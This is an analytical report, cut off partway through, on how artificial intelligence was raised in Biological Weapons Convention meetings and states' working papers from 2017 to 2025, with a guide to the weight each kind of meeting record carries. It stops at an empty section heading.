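# Artificial intelligence in Biological Weapons Convention meetings and review conferences, 2017–2025

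## The Convention, its meetings and the records they leave

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, or "the Convention") bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It now has 189 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Those states meet in Geneva, more than once in most years, partly to consider how new science affects the ban. Artificial intelligence (AI) has come up in their meetings since at least 2019. The treaty has no inspectors and no standing scientific panel whose reports one could look up, so finding out who raised AI, and in what words, takes some knowledge of how the treaty works.

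### What the treaty bans, and why nobody inspects

Under Article I, each state party undertakes never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that cannot be justified by a peaceful purpose such as medicine or protection. Legality depends on purpose, so a flask of anthrax bacteria that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory would be unlawful in a weapons programme. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* describes this ban as covering natural and artificial agents, whatever the method of production. A toxin designed on a computer therefore falls under Article I on the same terms as one from a plant.

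Under Article X, the other half of the Convention's bargain, states undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in it. States have long disagreed about how much weight this promise carries. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, described the two positions in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The 2018 Meetings of Experts* (2018). Some delegations see the Convention as a security treaty whose controls should simply avoid hindering peaceful work, while others hold that every article deserves equal effort. That year the United Kingdom and the United States stressed how few export licences they refuse. Brazil and Iran answered that the figures leave out sales that companies never pursue because they expect a refusal. Delegates have much the same argument about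 each new technology, including AI.

Article XII provides for the Review Conference, which meets about every five years to examine how the Convention is working. The review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention", so scientific change is on the agenda of every review. The article does not say who should assess these developments, and in practice governments have done it themselves. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (BWC Review Conference, 2022) records that the conference's background paper on science was to draw on whatever states parties submitted. The Implementation Support Unit, the small UN secretariat that serves the Convention, was responsible for compiling it. States have since been negotiating a science advisory mechanism, a standing body that would take over the assessment.

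The Convention has no body that checks compliance. A state that suspects a breach has little recourse beyond consulting the other parties under Article V or asking the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. The Convention also has little money. *A key role for scientists in strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Shang, Sheff and Dando, 2023) compares its budget of less than $0.7 million with the $77 million for the chemical weapons treaty and its implementing organisation. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the Convention's Implementation Support Unit had a staff of three in 2016. The 2022 review conference added one post.

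States tried to strengthen the Convention by negotiating a protocol centred on verification. The Ad Hoc Group, which a special conference set up in 1994, worked on it for years, but the talks collapsed in July 2001 when the United States rejected the draft (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024). The Fifth Review Conference, later that year, could not reach a conclusion, so delegates suspended it until 2002 (BioWeapons Prevention Project, *The BWC Working Group*, 2023). Some non-aligned states had also objected, rejecting the way one of the two draft texts was put together (Guthrie, *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections*, CBW Events, 2023).

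Article I itself is part of the difficulty. Littlewood and Lentzos argue that counting materials and equipment cannot settle whether a state complies, because the ban depends on purpose. Russia still favours a quantitative approach and, along with China and Iran, still wants a binding treaty on the older model. SIPRI reports that two decades after the collapse, the United States was telling other parties it would oppose any new call that ignored the technical and political problems of 2001.

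These meetings adopt texts by consensus, which means that a text passes when no delegation objects to it. Delegations rarely get all they want, Guthrie explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but they can agree as long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses. On 16 December 2022, the last day of the Ninth Review Conference, the president asked whether delegates could accept the draft that reviewed the treaty article by article. After many minutes of near silence, Russia said it could not agree, and that whole part was dropped from the Final Document, including what it said about science. Guthrie calls this "consensus by deletion" in CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). He suspected that the passage on Article VI would have been the hardest to agree, after Russia's allegations about US-funded laboratories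 in Ukraine.

### The meetings since 2016

Between Review Conferences, the states hold smaller meetings, and each time they must agree on what those meetings are for. At the Eighth Review Conference in November 2016, they considered several proposals but reached consensus on none, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The 2017 Meeting of States Parties* (2017). They kept only the annual Meeting of States Parties, which takes decisions between reviews. The Trench, a disarmament blog, complained that it survived "without a sense of purpose".

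The 2017 Meeting of States Parties repaired the damage by agreeing to hold five short Meetings of Experts a year from 2018 to 2020. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, noted that much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. One of the five meetings, MX2, covered science and technology and had two days. Its topics, listed in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017), included a review of relevant developments "with a particular attention to positive implications", risk assessment, a code of conduct for scientists and, for 2018, genome editing. AI was not listed, so a delegate who wanted to discuss it had to use a general heading, such as "any other science and technology developments".

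| Date | Meeting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7–25 November 2016 | Eighth Review Conference | Fails to agree a programme of work |
| 4–8 December 2017 | Meeting of States Parties | Agrees a programme for 2018–2020 |
| 9–10 August 2018 | MX2 | Genome editing is the special topic; Brazil chairs |
| 31 July and 2 August 2019 | MX2 | Belarus chairs |
| 1–2 September 2021 | MX2 (the delayed 2020 meeting) | Japan chairs |
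| 28 November–16 December 2022 | Ninth Review Conference | Creates the Working Group; drops the article-by-article review |
| 15–16 March 2023 | Working Group, first session | Settles organisation only |
| 7–18 August and 4–8 December 2023 | Working Group, second and third sessions | Substantive work begins |
| 2024 | Working Group, fourth and fifth sessions | Work continues |
| 2025 | Working Group, sixth and seventh sessions | Negotiation of a draft final report; the seventh session is on 8–12 December |
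| 2026 | Working Group, eighth to tenth sessions | February, 17–21 August, and a last session due on 7–11 December |
| 2027 | Tenth Review Conference | Due to consider the Working Group's results |

COVID-19 caused the gap in meetings in 2020, as the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *MX2 on scientific and technological developments* (2021) explains. The Implementation Support Unit and the chairs ran webinars that autumn, but SIPRI notes that these "held no formal status". In its 2022 Final Document, the BWC Review Conference expressed regret that states had reached no consensus on the expert meetings' deliberations or any outcomes from them. So nothing delegates said about AI at MX2's three meetings over four years became an agreed conclusion.

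The Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, whose task is to recommend measures for doing so, took over in 2023. After its August 2026 session, it had five working days left and no final report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

### What each kind of record can prove

These meetings produce many documents, and readers can easily mistake a sentence that one person wrote and nobody else agreed to for "the BWC's view". In general, a record carries more weight when more of the membership supports it.

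Substantive texts that states adopt by consensus carry the most weight, especially the decisions and declarations of Review Conferences. If one of these texts mentions AI, no participating state was willing to block the wording. The record can't prove more than that, and it doesn't show that states were enthusiastic. The absence of AI from a text proves much less, given what happened in December 2022.

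States also adopt procedural reports by consensus, but these reports cover only the basic facts of a meeting: who attended, who spoke under which item, and which papers delegations introduced. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) is typical. Under the item on "any other" developments, it lists fourteen states that joined the discussion, including Kenya, but records what they said only as "various views were expressed".

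The same document annexes a summary of the meeting that the chair wrote on his own responsibility. The BWC Meeting of Experts noted that this summary "had not been agreed and had no status". The words "artificial intelligence" appear only in this annex, in a passage about AI, cyber technologies and biotechnologies converging, and the chair attributed the discussion to "States Parties" in general. A chair's summary is therefore decent evidence that a subject came up, but poor evidence of who cares about it. The two parts of the document together show that AI came up under this item and that fourteen states, the European Union, two international organisations and a guest speaker took the floor, but not which of them raised AI.

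Proposed language can also move down this order. In 2019 one delegation wanted the agreed part of the MX2 report to recommend a scientific advisory committee. Others objected, some to the idea and some to the precedent, and the proposal went into the chair's summary instead, attributed to "one State Party". Guthrie identifies the state as Russia in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The conclusion of MX2 and a look to MX3 on national implementation* (2019).

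Working papers rank lower because each one binds only the state or states that submit it. But they are much better evidence of a single government's views than a chair's summary, since its officials chose the words and put the country's name on them. States submitted twelve working papers to MX2 in 2018, by SIPRI's count, and seven in 2019. The sponsors can change between versions. For example, Chile's name appears on a 2019 German paper only in the corrected version.

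An oral statement proves what a delegation said on the day, but a statement made on behalf of a group is weak evidence of any one member's position. For example, when Venezuela spoke for the non-aligned states in 2019, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru submitted notes about its statements. Guthrie attributed the notes to regional politics.

Guest talks do not carry any government's authority. The chair invites outside experts, who speak "without prejudice to the positions of the States Parties", and a talk shows at most that delegates had the chance to hear an idea. Governments, academies and campaign groups also hold side events at breakfast or lunch, outside the formal proceedings. A side event shows only that its organiser thought the subject worth discussing. SIPRI counted eight side events around MX2 in 2019, twice as many as the year before.

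Drafts do not fit neatly in this order. The chair of the Working Group has circulated successive versions of a final report, including the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025). Delegations accept individual paragraphs *ad referendum*, or provisionally. CBW Events explains that this acceptance does not bind them if the document as a whole fails. A draft shows that certain wording was under discussion on a certain date.

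Unofficial sources fill many of the gaps. The BioWeapons Prevention Project has published daily reports on BWC meetings since 2006, and Guthrie's reports often name the speaker where the official text does not. But they are short. In 2018 he aimed to note only the first time each delegation spoke on a sub-topic, and partway through the series he switched from listing speakers to picking out themes. His report on the closing day of MX2 in 2019 does not mention AI, but the chair's summary of the two-day meeting does, so anyone who searched only that report could wrongly conclude that AI did not come up at the meeting.

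UN recordings are fuller but slower to use. UN Geneva's *Meeting of Experts* (2018) is an audio file with an index of speakers. The webcast of the same meetings showed the speakers but not their slides, as Guthrie complained. By 2021 the Implementation Support Unit was also posting automated transcripts, which CBW Events' *MX4 on assistance, response and preparedness* (2021) calls experimental. The United Nations warns users of its current transcript service that speech recognition produces the text, which is not an official record. Some negotiation leaves no public record. At the 2022 Review Conference, for example, the drafting committee held no formal meetings and worked in private.

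A topic may therefore have been discussed at a meeting even if the summary does not mention it. A search that finds nothing supports only the statement "not found in the records searched", with the names of those records.

### Six framings and a rule for assigning them

Delegates have used several vocabularies to discuss computing in biology, and telling them apart requires defining three terms. Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and analyse biological data, such as the order of the chemical letters in a stretch of DNA, and it long predates the current wave of AI. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. A user who asks one for a protein that sticks to a given virus might get a protein that does not exist in nature. A language model is trained mainly on text and can answer questions and carry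 out tasks. The most capable language models at a given date are called "frontier" models.

Six framings cover most of what the records contain.

| Framing | The words present AI or computing as |
|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | Data, sequence analysis or modelling in biology, with AI not a subject of its own |
| Convergence | One of several fields merging with biology, alongside chemistry, robotics or cyber technology |
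| Design tool | A model that predicts or designs molecules, proteins or genomes |
| Language model | A chatbot or other model that works mainly with text, "frontier" models included |
| Verification | A means of checking whether states comply with the Convention |
| Access | A benefit to share under Article X, or one that controls might withhold |

Labels are based on the words on the page, not on what the speaker probably had in mind. A passage can take more than one label, and often should, because verification and access describe what a state wants from the technology, or fears losing, while the other four framings describe the technology itself. A delegate who spoke of "sequence analysis" in 2018 may have been thinking of machine learning, but a reader who assumes so will count too many mentions of AI, date them too early, and be unable to tell whether talk of language models ever displaced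 the older talk.

For example, the invented sentence "AI and robotics are merging with biology, and export controls must not keep the benefits from developing countries" gets two labels. It gets the convergence label because it names AI as one of two fields merging with biology, and the access label because it treats AI as a benefit that controls might withhold. It does not get the design tool label because, although the speaker may have had protein design in mind, no word in the sentence refers to designing or predicting anything. A shorter version, "AI is changing biology", would count as a mention of AI with no framing.

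## Discussion in the expert meetings on science and technology, 2018 to 2021

The yearly Meeting of Experts on science and technology (MX2) took place in 2018, 2019 and 2021. In 2019, an invited speaker talked about AI, and the chair gave it one sentence in his summary. Richard Guthrie's daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP) from 2018 and 2021 mention gene editing, gene drives and many other topics, but not AI.

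### The 2018 meeting on genome editing

The first MX2 took place on 9 and 10 August 2018 at the Palais des Nations in Geneva. It still had no chair when BWPP's *MX report 1* (2018) came out on 7 August. Delegates learned later that day that Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil would chair the meeting, which left little time to prepare. The United Nations (2018) agenda gave genome editing, the year's special topic, its own item, number 7, followed by an item for "any other" developments.

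Two people spoke as guests of the meeting. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan presented *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, the work of a US National Academies panel he had chaired. According to BWPP's *MX report 4* (2018), Imperiale suggested four factors for judging how worrying a capability is: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker has, and how far others could limit the harm. These factors would suit software as well as gene editors, but the report does not mention anyone applying them to software. The other guest, Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, spoke about codes of conduct for scientists.

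The first day's discussion of new science covered four developments:

- CRISPR/Cas9, a method for editing genetic sequences precisely.
- Gene drives, which in theory push a genetic change through a whole population over successive generations.
- Advances in gene sequencing.
- Metabolic pathway engineering, which alters a cell's internal chemistry so that it makes products it would not normally make.

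Sequencing is the closest to computing, but BWPP explains the term as the ability to make long strands of genetic code accurately and cheaply. That is laboratory work, so under the rule for assigning framings it does not count even as bioinformatics.

Genome editing took up much of the second day. According to BWPP's *MX report 5* (2018), Switzerland, Australia, the United Kingdom and Iran introduced papers on it, and speakers mentioned CRISPR more than any other technique. Speakers pointed out that genetic modification is only one of many steps towards a working weapon. The Netherlands thought that a deliberate attack in the following five years was more likely to involve a natural organism than an engineered one, and France agreed. Others wanted regulators to focus on how people use a new process, since the same process can lead to good or bad products.

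The catch-all item took a little over an hour of the morning, judging by UN Geneva's log of the recording. Switzerland described DNA origami, in which researchers fold strands of DNA into three-dimensional shapes that can exert force or carry a chemical payload. An expert from the 1540 Committee, the UN Security Council body that works to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, raised "intangible transfers", meaning the movement of knowledge rather than equipment. The log also shows Brazil speaking for two minutes between Mexico and the chemical weapons organisation, but BWPP's daily report omits Brazil from its list of speakers for the item.

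A search of the two BWPP daily reports on the 2018 meeting found no mention of AI. This supports the claim that AI was not a prominent subject, but not that it went unmentioned. The search did not cover the official report, the summary that Dalcero wrote as chair, or the meeting's papers, and any of these could contain a passing mention. The papers include a review of science and technology by the chemical weapons organisation's advisory board, which the Implementation Support Unit circulated and UNODA lists among the meeting's documents. An outside account, *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges* (Mackby, 2018), also suggests that AI was not prominent, since it led with the potential abuse of gene editing.

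### The 2019 meeting and the Pauwels talk

MX2 met again on 31 July and 2 August 2019. Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus chaired, and 96 states parties attended. Genome editing was no longer on the agenda, which left four substantive topics: the general review of science, risk assessment, codes of conduct, and the catch-all item, now numbered 7.

Nikolaichik took the catch-all item first, explaining that he wanted delegations to have "the freshest information" about events elsewhere and possible trends before they moved on to the other items. The change was "not without controversy", according to BWPP's *MX report 4* (2019), although a student who attended wrote in The Trench's *Experiences of a student at the Meetings of Experts* (2019) that most delegations did not mind. The change mattered for AI because the item filled most of the first morning, when it might otherwise have been left with whatever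 time remained on the last afternoon.

Eleonore Pauwels of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, spoke first, as a guest of the meeting. Speakers from the chemical weapons organisation and the World Health Organization (WHO) then discussed science advice and foresight about research that people could misuse. Each talk led to several rounds of questions.

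Accounts of the Pauwels talk differ. In BWPP's report, Guthrie described its subject as the interface between biosciences and cybertechnologies, without using the words "artificial intelligence". The student in The Trench remembered a talk about the convergence of AI, cyber development and biotechnology. *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2019), by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows these meetings, mentions an overview of "new hybrid security threats" arising from the convergence of the same three fields. According to the report, those present acknowledged that the international community understood such threats poorly.

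Guthrie's short account of the substance mixes the speakers' points with those of other participants. According to the account, convergence can mean much more than overlap, and some combinations of biology and computing will be "game changers", for good and ill. Many will be complex hybrids that do not fit the usual categories. The only reference to AI, under any name, is an analogy about computer security. Just as new vaccines are often the best defence against modified disease agents, more machine learning may be the best defence against someone using machine learning on cyber systems. The account does not mention the use of AI to design a pathogen.

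*Experts Face BWC Tensions, Developments* (Mackby, 2019) gives the most specific examples from that summer. One presenter warned that automated laboratories could edit genes to make a pathogen more infectious or resistant to vaccines. The presenter also warned that AI malware could destroy or contaminate stocks of vaccines and of cell or immune therapies, and that someone could use machine learning to disrupt medical information in a hospital network. The two AI examples are attacks on health systems through their computers. Neither uses a model to predict or design a molecule, so neither gets the design tool label.

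It is unclear who gave that presentation. Mackby attributed it only to the United States ("One U.S. presentation"), in an article covering all five expert meetings. Pauwels is the most likely speaker, because the content resembles what others reported of the Pauwels talk and the Wilson Center is American. But the other two guests at MX2, Katie Bowman and Nancy Connell, also came from US institutions, and the US delegation spoke too. If a US delegate gave the presentation, it was the only government warning about AI at a BWC meeting in 2019. The evidence is too thin to count the passage as a US position or to rule one out.

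### Who raised AI in 2019

The United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019) lists fourteen states that joined the discussion under item 7: Botswana, Brazil, Canada, China, Germany, India, Iran, Iraq, Japan, Kenya, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The list covers everything discussed under the item, not only AI, so a delegation that ignored the Pauwels talk but asked the chemical weapons organisation how it chose its scientific advisers would be on it. Many delegations were interested in scientific advice. Nikolaichik noted "considerable interest" in the presentation on it and gave the subject a long paragraph, but gave AI only one sentence. Reaching Critical Will names Germany, Switzerland, India, China, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and Iran as taking positions at MX2 on whether the Convention should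 have its own arrangement for scientific advice. All eight are among the fourteen delegations on the list, and that debate alone could explain their presence.

The chair's summary does not identify who discussed AI. Nikolaichik wrote only that the implications "were discussed", which would be true even if only Pauwels and the people asking questions had spoken about them. The records show that a guest spoke about AI, that the subject came up in discussion, and that the chair included a sentence on it, but not that any government arrived with a position on it.

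The summary deals with the subject in paragraphs 21 and 22, which are a good test of the framings because they are written in ordinary diplomatic prose.

| Words in the chair's summary | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "convergence between cyber technologies, artificial intelligence and biotechnologies" (21) | Convergence | Names AI as one of three fields coming together |
| Information and new technologies have become "much more widespread" (21) | None | Describes how far they have spread, without asking anyone to share them |
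| "potential risks of misuse" (22) | None | Risk is not one of the six framings and can accompany any of them |
| Tools "at the interface between cyber and biosecurity" (22) | Convergence | Sets computing beside biology, though without AI |
| Benefits "should be widely shared among all States Parties" (22) | Access | Treats the technologies as a good to share, and goes on to oppose restrictions on exchange |

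Paragraph 21 has the label "convergence", and paragraph 22 has the labels "convergence" and "access". Neither passage covers biological design tools, language models or the verification of compliance.

The access label needs care because the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in paragraph 22. It refers to sharing the benefits of "these new technologies", meaning all three fields in the previous paragraph. Some delegates may have wanted access to AI, but the wording would fit equally well if they were thinking only of vaccines and laboratory equipment. The same demand appears under other items in the summary that do not mention AI. Under the general review of science, for example, the chair recorded a warning that possible misuse should not become a pretext for restricting scientific exchange and technology transfer. Delegates were applying a familiar Article X argument to a new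 list of technologies, so paragraph 22 is weak evidence that anyone had considered the benefits of AI in particular.

This document also uses few of the older terms. Connell, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, spoke about technologies that might reduce catastrophic biological risks. The chair's examples from that part of the meeting include "ubiquitous genomic sequencing and sensing", along with 3D printing of chemicals and biologics. The sequencing example is close to bioinformatics, but it describes reading DNA everywhere and does not mention analysing the data. In this summary, at least, AI was introduced alongside cyber technology rather than through an established discussion of biological data.

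### The 2021 meeting and India's presentation

The third MX2, postponed from 2020, took place on 1 and 2 September 2021, with Kazuhiro Nakai of Japan as chair. UNODA's page for the meeting lists the same four topics as in 2019. Many delegates watched online, and some speakers joined by video or sent recordings.

Most of the discussion was instead about how the Convention should organise its scientific advice. Nakai had drawn up a chart comparing the proposals and held informal consultations on it in August. He opened the meeting by asking for "tangible and concrete outcomes" from the coming Review Conference. The reports that begin with CBW Events' *MX report 1* (2021) describe the debate that followed. Russia updated its plan for a scientific advisory committee. Germany brought in the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which set out three models: a selected panel, a body open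 to experts from every willing state, and a hybrid of the two. Switzerland thought the apparent choice between the first two was becoming a search for a balance between them. Iran raised the possibility of creating a cooperation committee, a long-standing demand under Article X, alongside any science review.

The first morning opened with these proposals, and 21 states spoke, according to UN Geneva's log. In 2019, no single topic had drawn more than 16 states into discussion. Delegations with little to say about a particular technology were evidently more willing to discuss who should assess technologies for them.

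The guests that year spoke on similar topics. Jenifer Mackby, the journalist who covered the earlier meetings, represented the Federation of American Scientists and reported on seminars about a science review. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins center and the InterAcademy Partnership presented guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct. The iGEM Foundation, which runs a synthetic biology competition, explained how it manages risk. A preparatory webinar in June had also included talks on the guidelines and on scientific advice, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2021).

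A technical presentation by India is the most likely to have covered AI. CBW Events gives its subject as "technology convergences" but does not describe its contents. India does not appear in UN Geneva's logs for either morning, so the talk was presumably in one of the two afternoon sessions.

Those two words are not enough to count as a mention of AI. India may well have used "convergence" to link AI with biology, as Pauwels had two years earlier. But the preview that CBW Events published a week before the meeting explained the term as a merging of scientific fields, "most notably biology and chemistry". That is an older concern, and an important one for a treaty that covers toxins. India could have discussed it at length without mentioning computers. The word also has an everyday diplomatic sense, as in Nakai's wish for delegations to move from exchanging views to a convergence of positions.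 Searching these records for "convergence" will therefore return many passages unrelated to technology.

The search again found no mention of AI in the 2021 records it covered, which were the CBW Events preview and summary of MX2. It did not cover India's slides, the chair's summary or the automatic transcripts that UNODA posted with the recordings of all four sessions, any of which could change this result. The transcripts of the two afternoon sessions are the ones to check for India.

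The accounts of the three meetings do not mention language models either. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after the last meeting.

### What the format allowed

MX2 had twelve working hours a year. CBW Events counted a little under nine hours of substantive discussion in 2021, which it considered very efficient by diplomatic standards. This was an average of a little over two hours for each of the four topics, including presentations.

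The short meetings also had no general debate. At the older expert meetings, which lasted a week or two, delegations spent the first day or longer on opening statements. BWPP explained in 2018 that meetings of one or two days had no time for them. Governments so lost the easiest place to make a brief remark about AI, and now had to fit it under an agenda item, submit a paper or give a technical presentation.

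After the 2018 meeting, BWPP complained that the number of delegations willing to speak on science "remains small". The participation lists for 2019 support this. Of the 96 states parties present, between 13 and 16 joined the discussion of each topic, and only six (Brazil, China, Iran, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all four. The silence of the other eighty or so on any given topic is very weak evidence of their views on it. Some had no scientist in the room, and others may have relied on Venezuela, which spoke for the non-aligned states on three of the four topics. There was no such group statement on item 7, where AI came up.

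With so few speakers, the choice of guests strongly affected what the meeting discussed. One delegation raised this in 2019, when all three guests came from US institutions, and asked for speakers from a wider range of regions. Nikolaichik replied that the invitation process was transparent and open, and he encouraged every state to nominate people. The delegation's concern was reasonable, since AI might not have appeared in the 2019 record if the chair had invited someone else to open item 7.

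The division into five meetings caused further trouble. Delegates could discuss new technologies at MX2, but national laws and export controls belonged to MX3, and BWPP noted in 2018 that neither meeting covered in detail how one affected the other. This gap would have hindered discussion of AI as much as it did discussion of gene editing, since much of what a government might do about either is national regulation.

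The annual Meeting of States Parties then had to consider what delegates had said at the expert meetings. In December 2018 it cut nearly all references to those meetings from its report, according to Reaching Critical Will, and recorded only that "no consensus was reached on possible outcomes". SIPRI called the result a "non-report". Nikolaichik prepared his 2019 summary in consultation with states parties, hoping it would help delegations prepare for that December's meeting and the next MX2. But the summary had no agreed status, and the procedure did not require the next chair to take up its sentence on AI.

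## Working papers submitted by states, 2017 to 2025

Records of the expert meetings show little about which governments raised artificial intelligence. Working papers ought to be the next source to check, because governments write them themselves. A full-text search of three papers, all by the United States, has so far found no mention of AI or language models. None of the 65 numbered papers from the 2022 Review Conference has AI in its title. The search did not cover the text of the papers most likely to discuss AI, which date from 2023 and 2024.

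### Computing in the science papers of 2011 and 2016

China began its submission to the Seventh Review Conference, dated 23 November 2011, with the "dual use" nature of biotechnology, meaning that the same technique can serve medicine or weapons. China argued that this makes full compliance with the Convention harder, but also spurs states to keep improving their compliance as circumstances change. The opening passage, the only part the search covered, does not mention computing.

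Scientists gave computing a minor role before the Eighth Review Conference in 2016. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a Royal Society booklet on scientific trends, drew on literature reviews and workshops. The organisers looked for developments since 2011 that could enable activities contrary to the treaty's aims, or that the treaty might not cover. They found no concrete example, only some future scenarios.

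In a summary with the same title, the Royal Society listed "sophisticated modelling of dispersal patterns", along with nanoparticles, among the advances that make a biological agent easier to deliver. According to the summary, anyone who wanted to use such leading-edge techniques for a weapon would probably still need the resources of a state. The bioinformatics label, which covers modelling in biology, barely fits this passage, because this kind of model describes how particles travel through the air, not how genes or proteins behave. Neither document comes from a government, so they show what delegates could have read at the time, not what any state thought.

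The InterAcademy Partnership (2016) listed papers on science that states had submitted to the preparatory meeting for the 2016 conference. Russia proposed a scientific advisory committee, the United States set out the features of an effective review process, and the United Kingdom described a future review process. Judging by their titles, these papers were mostly about who should review science and how, rather than any particular technology.

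Switzerland addressed the same subject in BWC/MSP/2017/WP.2 (2017), recalling that the president of the 2016 conference had proposed a dedicated working group on science and technology. It saw "a significant degree of convergence" among the various proposals. Because "convergence" has its everyday diplomatic sense here, this report does not apply the convergence label to the paper.

### What the search covered

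The search used seven terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "bioinformatics", "computational", "big data", "language model" and "design tool". It covered the full text of three papers:

- the United States' *Recent Advances in Gene Editing and Synthesis Technologies and their Implications* (2018), for that year's expert meeting on science;
- the United States' *Approaches to Risk and Benefit Assessment for Advances in the Life Sciences* (2019), for the following year's meeting;
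- the United States' *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2023), for the Working Group's third session, in a version revised the next month.

Of the seven terms, only "computational" appears. It occurs once, in a footnote to the 2018 paper, in the title of a journal article. The table also lists the closest terms that a reader might mistake for references to AI.

| State | Date | Document symbol | Exact term | Framing |
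|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 July 2018 | BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5 | "computational model" (in the title of a cited article) | Bioinformatics |
| United States | 31 July 2018 | BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5 | "complex computation" | Bioinformatics |
| United States | 31 July 2018 | BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5 | "public internet databases such as GenBank" | Bioinformatics |
| United States | 31 July 2018 | BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5 | "nanotechnology and automation" | None: neither AI nor computing |
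| United States | 31 July 2018 | BWC/MSP/2018/MX.2/WP.5 | "tools to facilitate design" | None: no word for a computer or a model |
| United States | 11 July 2019 | BWC/MSP/2019/MX.2/WP.3 | "convergence with other technologies" | None: the technologies have no names |
| United States | 4 January 2024 | BWC/WG/3/WP.9/Rev.1 | No term for AI or computing | None |

These three papers are a small sample, including one of the twelve that SIPRI counted for the 2018 meeting and one of the seven it counted for 2019. The 2018 figure may overstate the number of papers from states, because UNODA lists WP.7 and WP.8 as coming from the Implementation Support Unit.

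The search did not cover the texts of the following papers:

- 2018: Switzerland (WP.2), Australia (WP.3), the United Kingdom (WP.4) and Iran (WP.6).
- 2019: Switzerland (WP.2), Australia (WP.4), Iran (WP.5), the United Kingdom (WP.6) and the non-aligned states (WP.7).
- 2021: all papers for the expert meeting on science.
- 2022: all 65 papers for the Ninth Review Conference, which the search covered by title only.
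- 2023–2025: all Working Group papers except the US one.

All three full texts come from the United States government, so they don't show what Swiss or Iranian officials wrote. They are good evidence that the United States, which had more AI companies than most countries, did not raise AI in these papers.

### The 2018 US paper on gene editing and synthesis

The 2018 paper from the United States comes closest to addressing artificial intelligence, although it treats computing as an ordinary part of biology. Submitted under the general review of science, it focuses on four capabilities: gene editing, metabolic pathway engineering, gene drives and gene synthesis. Delegates discussed nearly the same list on the first day of the meeting. Guthrie's report of that day lists "gene sequencing" instead of gene synthesis, but describes it as making long strands of genetic code, which is synthesis.

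US officials concluded that progress in gene editing by itself "may have a limited impact on the overall BW risk". They noted that past weapons programmes had altered natural pathogens to make them deadlier, easier to spread or harder to treat, and that newer tools might simplify this work. But the makers of a weapon must also keep it stable, produce it in quantity and have a way to deliver it. The officials considered these the most challenging steps, whatever technology was used to make the agent.

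The 2018 paper did allow for one way this could change. If "nanotechnology and automation" developed in parallel with genetic engineering and merged with it, production and delivery might become easier, and the misuse of gene editing would then become a greater risk. People later made the same kind of argument about AI, but this passage does not count as a mention of AI. In 2018, "automation" could just as well have meant a robot arm that moves liquid between tubes as a laboratory run by an AI system.

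The officials described computation as one reason the work is hard. Metabolic pathway engineering "requires sophisticated tools for rational design and complex computation". Researchers had already used microbes to make opioids and a toxin found in marine snails. The officials worried that better and more accessible genetic tools were lowering the technical barriers, but they did not suggest that better software was doing so. They also did not raise the possibility that a model could carry out the design and computation for a less skilled user, which would remove part of the difficulty they described.

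Biological data plays a larger part in the paper's discussion of gene synthesis. The United States noted that companies could make ever longer stretches of DNA at falling cost, and that the genetic sequences of most known human viruses were available in public databases such as GenBank. This made it possible to synthesise the genome of almost any virus that infects mammals. Researchers had recreated polio virus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and had more recently done the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The United States warned that controls which rely mainly on restricting access to existing pathogens "may be insufficient".

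This argument has more to do with computing than anything else in the three papers. The argument is that information is a route to a pathogen, so a locked freezer no longer protects against someone who can download the sequence and order the DNA. The officials also gave reasons not to exaggerate the risk. A synthetic genome is not yet a working virus, and most viruses need living cells, time and considerable expertise before they will "boot", the paper's term for this last step. Bacteria were much harder still, and researchers could not yet recreate organisms such as yeast at all.

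Synthesis companies also offered customers "tools to facilitate design", for example by adjusting a gene so that it works well in the organism that will receive it. Software usually does this job, but the phrase is not counted under the design tool framing because the paper does not mention software, let alone a model trained on biological data.

The passage on gene drives also mentions computer models. These had predicted outcomes ranging from insects evolving resistance, which would make a drive useless, to drives that worked and had either intended or unintended effects. The officials noted that nobody had yet run a field trial, and recommended precautions. The passage describes using models to forecast the possible effects of a biological technique, but not to design anything.

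In the paper, the United States asked other governments to adopt national policies on biosafety and biosecurity, share them with one another, and look for ways to align them. Many synthesis companies already checked customers and orders against industry or US government guidance, but others did not, and US officials thought that closing this gap would take international discussion. The paper contained nothing addressed to AI companies.

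### Risk assessment in the 2019 papers

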